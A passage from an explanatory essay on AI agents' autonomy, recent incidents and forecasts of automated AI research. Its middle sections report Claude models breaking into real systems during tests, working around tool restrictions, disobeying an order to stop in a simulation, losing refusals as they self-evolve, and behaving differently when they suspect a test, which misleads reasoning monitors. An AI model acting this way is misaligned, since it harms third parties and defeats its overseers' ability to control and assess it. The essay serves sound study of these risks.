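One person may also be supervising several agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The practice is less common outside research, but Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone supervising three agents can give each at most a third of their attention, on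 average.

### Three long jobs that succeeded

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran the whole time, together they worked for about 880,000 hours, or about a century. Nobody could have followed all that work, but a computer could check the finished proof.

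People chose the problem and may also have supplied some of the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute makes it hard to say how much of the method came from the agents.

In July, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the effort at 60 hours and about $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it the next day. Because the researcher worked with the model, the 60 hours do not measure how long the model worked alone.

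The same month, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude moved Bun, a large software project with about 535,000 lines of code, to Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. Reading all the original code in 11 ten-hour days would mean about 80 lines a minute, so the engineer presumably relied more on tests and spot checks than on reading.

People set the goal in all three cases, and checking the result was much easier than producing it. Software can verify a proof, cryptographers can examine an attack, and engineers can compare a translated program with the original. These cases are good evidence that agents can work for long periods with little supervision when the results are easy to check. They don't show how often similar attempts fail, because companies seldom publicise failures.

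### When agents overstepped

Someone who checks only an agent's result may learn nothing about what the agent did to get it. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. They were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In each of the seven runs involved, the model did 10 to 34 hours of active work without a human turn. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look, which gave them a lot of freedom over method.

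The models differed in how they treated the evidence that the systems were real:

- Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake.
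- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic's later experiments show that its July explanation of the first three incidents was too generous to Mythos 5. It had described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe they were attacking a simulation, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still explains them in much the same way. But when the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding work, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers replayed the run with clearer evidence that the system was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped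 only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers call this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interprets evidence to justify continuing. They call the other recurring fault *recklessness*, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when that could cause harm. The internal model's good outcome may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most replays.

The configuration error can't explain every case, because Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access for the tests discussed in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

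Less serious cases occurred outside security testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server when they shouldn't have, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data or got around limits on their own tools. The company found minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of these cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

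How often agents behave this way depends heavily on the setting. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents as severe as the original four. In the British tests, a model had to attack a network with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and more than a fifth of runs went out of bounds. Neither result is a good estimate of how often an agent fixing bugs at a shop would do the same.

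### New goals, or reckless pursuit of assigned ones?

Behaviour is evidence of a new goal only if it makes no sense as a way of doing the assigned task. Publishing a malicious package made sense only as a way to find the hidden data, so it isn't evidence of a new goal. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, which would be odd if they wanted access to these systems for its own sake.

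The case closest to goal-setting occurred in July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. Nobody had specified that task, so the model partly set its own goal, but it did so because it had been told to invent tasks.

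Simulations have produced clearer examples of models acting on their own aims. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models that worked against a user's instructions to protect another model or steer a human colleague. In one simulation, reported by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Claude found that a new AI model seemed to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told Claude to drop the matter, but it kept raising the alarm and coached an employee on whistleblowing. Claude's concern for safety presumably came from its training, but no assignment can explain why it continued after a direct order to stop.

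The real incidents of 2026, in which models entered organisations' systems, therefore look like reckless pursuit of assigned goals. Clearer limits may be enough to prevent this behaviour in some models. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 needed much stronger evidence before it stopped, which suggests a fault in the model that better instructions would only partly correct.

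### How learning can erode safe behaviour

The models in these incidents did not change as they worked. An agent that updates itself can start out safe and become less safe, even if nobody attacks it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for changes to an agent's notes, weights, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls that the harness makes for each task).

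In one test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B made notes of strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs, with and without those notes in its context. In a separate test, software redesigned another agent's workflow to raise its programming scores. As simple fixes, the researchers told the first agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, and they added a safety reminder to the second agent's workflow.

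| Response to harmful requests | Before the change | After the change | With the simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, agent with notes | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Carried out, agent with notes | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Refused, agent with new workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Carried out, agent with new workflow | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Shao and colleagues suspect that the first agent relied too much on its past experience. Every repair task had called for working code rather than a refusal. The test compared the agent with and without notes, so a longer prompt may account for part of the drop. In the workflow test, the new design produced three answers and combined them, tending to favour the most detailed one, which could be the most harmful one if the request was harmful.

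A single event can also teach an agent a bad lesson. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved safely until it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply. At the online shop, such an agent might start offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. The researchers also gave seven models invented histories containing similar shortcuts. On average, the models chose an action that served the shortcut rather than the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the histories. Because the researchers designed the histories to prompt this behavior, the figure measures how easily models can be misled, not how often they are misled in use.

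Changes to the weights were more gradual. The Absolute Zero models, which learned from programming problems they wrote themselves, became less safe as training went on, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Many of these were base models, which have had little safety training, so they are a poor guide to how much safety a finished product would lose. But a computer-use agent trained on tasks chosen to match its weaknesses also stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. This resembles the way new training makes models forget other skills, but here they lost the ability to refuse when they should.

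To test the effect of self-made tools, the researchers gave agents a harmless task followed by a similar one with a security risk. On average across eight models, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. About half of these involved a flawed tool from the first task, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. This is weaker evidence that self-made tools make agents less safe, because the researchers didn't test whether agents would make the same mistakes when writing new code for the second task.

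These models are now old, and newer ones may hold up better. But Lin and colleagues give a reason to expect the problem to outlast any one model. When an agent keeps what it learns, a bad influence can survive in a note, a tool or the weights and shape what the agent learns next. A useful but flawed tool is particularly likely to stay because it keeps helping with tasks. In one open-source system they tested, all 40 attacks left a lasting change. Because the attacks were deliberate, they show how well harmful changes persist, but not how often they arise by accident.

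To catch such changes in the weights, the shop would have to run the same safety tests after every update and go back to an earlier version if the results got worse.

### When a model suspects a test

Such tests are useful only if the agent behaves in them as it would in real use. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested.

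A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $m_t$ when it suspects a test and $m_r$ when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in a fraction $q$ of test runs. The evaluator will measure

$$q\,m_t + (1-q)\,m_r$$

Suppose $m_t$ is 2%, $m_r$ is 20% and $q$ is 0.9. The test then gives a rate of 3.8%, about a fifth of the rate when the model thinks its actions are real. In practice, evaluators rarely know $q$, because a model can suspect a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown many signs of recognising the tests. In a passage Willison quotes, the company wrote that it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

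A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be judged, but it may also take more risks if it thinks nobody real can get hurt, as Mythos 5 did while insisting that the real internet was simulated. Its stated belief misled people, and when Anthropic ran the transcript through a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, the monitor also treated the environment as simulated and missed the incident. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

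Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% can't show what they would do on the real internet.

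## Forecasts compared with demonstrated abilities

Forecasts about AI agents mostly concern jobs and AI research, but many depend on agents learning from experience or choosing their own goals. Someone who expects agents to replace office workers, for example, may assume that an agent can learn a job over several months, as a new employee does. Several well-known forecasts date from 2025, so there is now more than a year of evidence to check them against.

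### The era of experience

In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI would soon learn mainly from its own actions. They thought imitating people was reaching its limits because good human data was running short in fields such as mathematics and coding, and because imitation alone can't produce knowledge that people don't already have. An agent that acts and observes the results makes its own data, which gets better as the agent does. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated about 100 million more.

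Silver and Sutton expected agents to have a single stream of experience lasting months or years, rather than a series of short conversations. A health agent could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and change its advice based on the results. Its reward would come from measurements such as heart rate, not from a person's opinion of how the advice sounded.

This forecast depends almost entirely on the agent's ability to learn from experience. The agent doesn't need to set its own goals, because the user asks to get fitter and the agent only works out which measurements to reward.

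Part of the forecast has come true. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and Cursor trains its coding agent on data from real use. But that agent is one model shared by many users, and no benchmark has tested a single agent over months. Silver and Sutton set no deadline, so it is hard to say whether progress is faster or slower than they expected.

### A scenario for 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a far more specific scenario. A fictional company's AI takes over its coding and then its research, until the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. In the story, the company updates one model's weights every day, using data from the previous day's version. A later model secretly works towards aims that nobody gave it.

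The scenario's speed depends on agents automating research, which they could do while pursuing goals that people assign. Self-chosen goals mainly affect how dangerous the scenario is, because a very capable model is much more threatening if it works against its developers. Evidence that AI research is speeding up therefore supports the scenario's dates, but not its account of the goals models would have.

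The title is also easy to misread as a median forecast. The scenario's writers later explained that 2027 was their most likely single year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance and 2028 a 15% chance, and spread the rest thinly over the following decades. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be well after 2028.

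In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the AI 2027 scenario's numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. A preliminary analysis in July, with more data, put the pace at about 75%. These figures are rough, because averaging the individual predictions instead of grouping them by category had already given 75% in February.

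The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also kept revising its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had based such dates on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If $u$ is the speed-up, $u_0$ its present value and $d$ the time that $u-1$ takes to double, then after time $t$

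$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Suppose engineers work three times as fast with AI as without it, and $d$ is six months. They would work five times as fast as without AI after six months, and nine times as fast after a year. The forecaster still has to decide what speed-up would make the engineers unnecessary.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued for a slower timetable in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). The argument has four steps:

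1. People are valuable at work largely because they learn the job. They build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements.
2. A language model doesn't do this. It starts each session with the abilities it had on release, and a manager can't give it feedback that lasts.
3. The available substitutes are poor. A written summary leaves out much of what a worker picks up, and training a model separately for every small part of a job is impractical.
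4. Companies therefore can't replace most workers with agents, even if the models are good at individual tasks.

Patel compared teaching AI to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Patel expected that by about 2032, AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do.

The first step, that workers are valuable largely because they learn, is plausible but hard to quantify. The second step now looks too strong. In Learn2Play Bench, for example, agents improved clearly when they kept their full histories. The third step has held up better, since rewriting notes often made agents perform worse and memory helped little on ordinary mixed tasks.

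The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. A company might replace workers with agents that never learn on the job, as long as the agents can do enough of the work from the start.

### Freelance projects as a test

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whether agents can do such work. Its 240 projects are paid freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, game development and video production, and the median project took the professional 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

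In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This change could determine whether an agent saves an employer time. If checking the agent's work takes one hour and a person needs 11.5 hours to redo a failed project, then at a 2.5% success rate the average project takes 12.2 hours of human time, compared with 11.5 hours without the agent. At 41.3%, it takes 7.8 hours, about a third less than without the agent. The agent begins to save time at a success rate of about 9%.

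Each project in the index is separate, so the rise doesn't depend on agents learning from one client's job to the next. The rise is therefore strong evidence against the idea that agents must learn on the job before they can do much valuable work. Better models can make up for some of what Patel thought was missing.

But freelance projects suit newcomers unusually well. The client writes a brief because the freelancer doesn't know the business, whereas an employee may get one line of instruction and fill in the rest from months of experience. The index leaves out physical work and work that depends on talking to the client or cooperating with a team. It doesn't test whether an agent can maintain a project for a year, learn a company's unwritten rules or decide which projects are worth doing. An agent that completes 41% of the projects can't necessarily replace 41% of freelancers, because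 freelancers also find clients, agree on briefs and make revisions.

Patel's own forecast has moved. By November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The fastest forecasts depend on one kind of work, AI research itself. The best outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

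The main public measurement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they should have, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Other developers may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

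METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a part in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this material could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable commercial and safety concern, but the public has to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most for forecasting.

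If AI has really doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve because developers find better methods and because they use more computing power. If better methods normally contribute $a$ to the rate of progress and extra computing contributes $c$, then doubling the total through methods alone requires a speed-up $m$ in methods such that

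$$ma + c = 2(a+c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

If computing contributes half as much as methods, $m$ is 2.5, and if it contributes equally, $m$ is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making them work faster doesn't speed up their discoveries by the same factor. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times faster for methods to improve 2 to 3 times faster. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up in labour has to be roughly 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

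The two figures agree surprisingly well, but both are uncertain. People often misjudge how much faster a tool makes them, and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. In the standard formula that Cotra uses, giving labour a weight of 70% instead of 50% would reduce the labour speed-up needed for $m = 2.5$ from about 6.3 to 3.7.

These results also count against a strong version of Patel's argument, because AI seems to be speeding up a demanding job without having learned it the way an employee would. But it has not replaced the employees. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs that it might.

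### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's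 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document from the previous day said Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier document is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic's declaration is therefore partly a forecast and shouldn't count as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

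### The new forecast for 2027

METR's report changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately and substantially slow AI development. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

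They estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which is roughly what METR's figures imply (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). They then estimate the arrival date in several ways:

| What they extrapolate | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Skill at choosing and designing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| How much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
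| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much extra speed-up each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to cases with a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They draw heavily on one company, and some use its staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. The full model gives a later date when the group also assumes that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. If METR's estimate is too high, several of these dates would shift in the same direction.

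A Superhuman AI Researcher wouldn't need to set its own overall goal, because a company could tell it to build a better model and let it choose the experiments. It would need to keep learning during long projects and to judge well which experiments are worth the computing time. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors don't show that agents have this judgement in general, because they improved on tests that people had chosen.

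### The case for slower change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day as the new forecast. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they doubt that this will transform society as fast as many forecasters think.

Most evaluations of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to verify, such as making a program pass its tests. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on these tasks and on long, messy ones with no clear answer. In their first results from CRUX, a project that tests agents on such messy tasks, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading agents. If AI research depends on open-ended work, rapid progress on benchmarks could be a misleading guide to how soon AI can take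 over that research.

The rest of their case is that once an AI can do something, people and organisations still have to change how they work, and this limits the pace of change more than the technology does. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. Their newer essay gives the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes two years and trials take eight, making discovery ten times as fast would cut the total from 10 years to 8.2.

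Kapoor and colleagues want to reduce such delays. They ask whether simulation or better regulation could make drug testing faster, and criticise people who treat preserving existing institutions as an end in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, despite the cars' better safety record, as an example of the harm this can do. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's risks instead of relying mainly on making models safe.

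The researchers' evidence about open-ended work is suggestive but limited. One round of rejected papers shows that agents fell short when tested, but only repeated tests, which the researchers plan to run with newer models, could show that the gap is growing. Results from the Remote Labor Index may count against a growing gap, because the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year even though people judge the work and many of the projects involve design. However, those projects come with detailed briefs, while a research paper requires its author to find a question worth answering.

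The argument about adoption is stronger, and METR's findings don't contradict it. Anthropic can adopt its own tools much faster than a hospital or a tax office can. The main disagreement is about what happens if AI becomes much better than people at research. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo expect it to find ways around many bottlenecks, while Kapoor and colleagues think this view often ignores how organisations and regulations work. AI can't shorten a clinical trial that must follow patients for five years, but it might reduce the number of trials that fail. The evidence so far can't settle how far a lower failure rate would make up for the length of trials.

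### Where the forecasts stand

| Forecast | Ability it assumes | Nearest measurement | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton: agents will learn mainly from their own experience | Learning over months or years | An average gain of about 25% of the possible improvement, the best in Continual Learning Bench | No test lasts for months, and few involve changes to the weights |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: automated research leads to superintelligence | Learning through frequent retraining, and self-chosen goals for the main danger | Numerical measures at about 75% of the predicted pace in July 2026 | AI doesn't yet do the most important research alone, and nobody has a reliable rate for self-chosen goals |
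| Patel: agents can't replace most workers until they learn on the job | Learning, as the missing ability | 41.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index | The projects are separate, so they don't test learning on the job |
| Lifland and colleagues: AI can replace the best AI researchers in 2027 | Learning during long projects, and research judgement | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before | People still direct the research, and most of the key evidence is secret |
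| Kapoor and colleagues: open-ended work and slow adoption will limit AI's effects | Goal-setting within open-ended research, as a weak point | Reviewers' rejection of agents' papers | One round of results can't show a trend |

None of the forecasts depends much on agents making their own tools. They assume that agents can write the code they need, which current models usually can. Whether an agent saves that code for later makes little difference to the predicted dates.

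Progress has most clearly beaten expectations in the acceleration of AI research. Less than three months before the November update, the chance that AI research would be moving at least 1.7 times as fast by that month was under 4% even in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

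Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's acceleration of progress at one company is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the scenario's numerical measures were behind schedule in July. Both findings can be true because the July grading covered many kinds of prediction, while the newer figure covers only the acceleration at that company.

Forecasts about self-chosen goals are much harder to check. Even the Continual Learning Exam doesn't test whether agents can set research goals, and the studies of agents left without a task don't show whether an agent can choose a worthwhile problem and pursue it for months. The most frightening part of *AI 2027* depends on how often a model in real use adopts an aim that conflicts with its assignment, and no one can say how often that happens.

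Researchers could measure part of this by giving agents and human scientists the same field, budget and freedom to choose a problem. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from agents could rate the chosen problems, then the results. But scientists often disagree about which problems matter, and it can take years to find out who was right.
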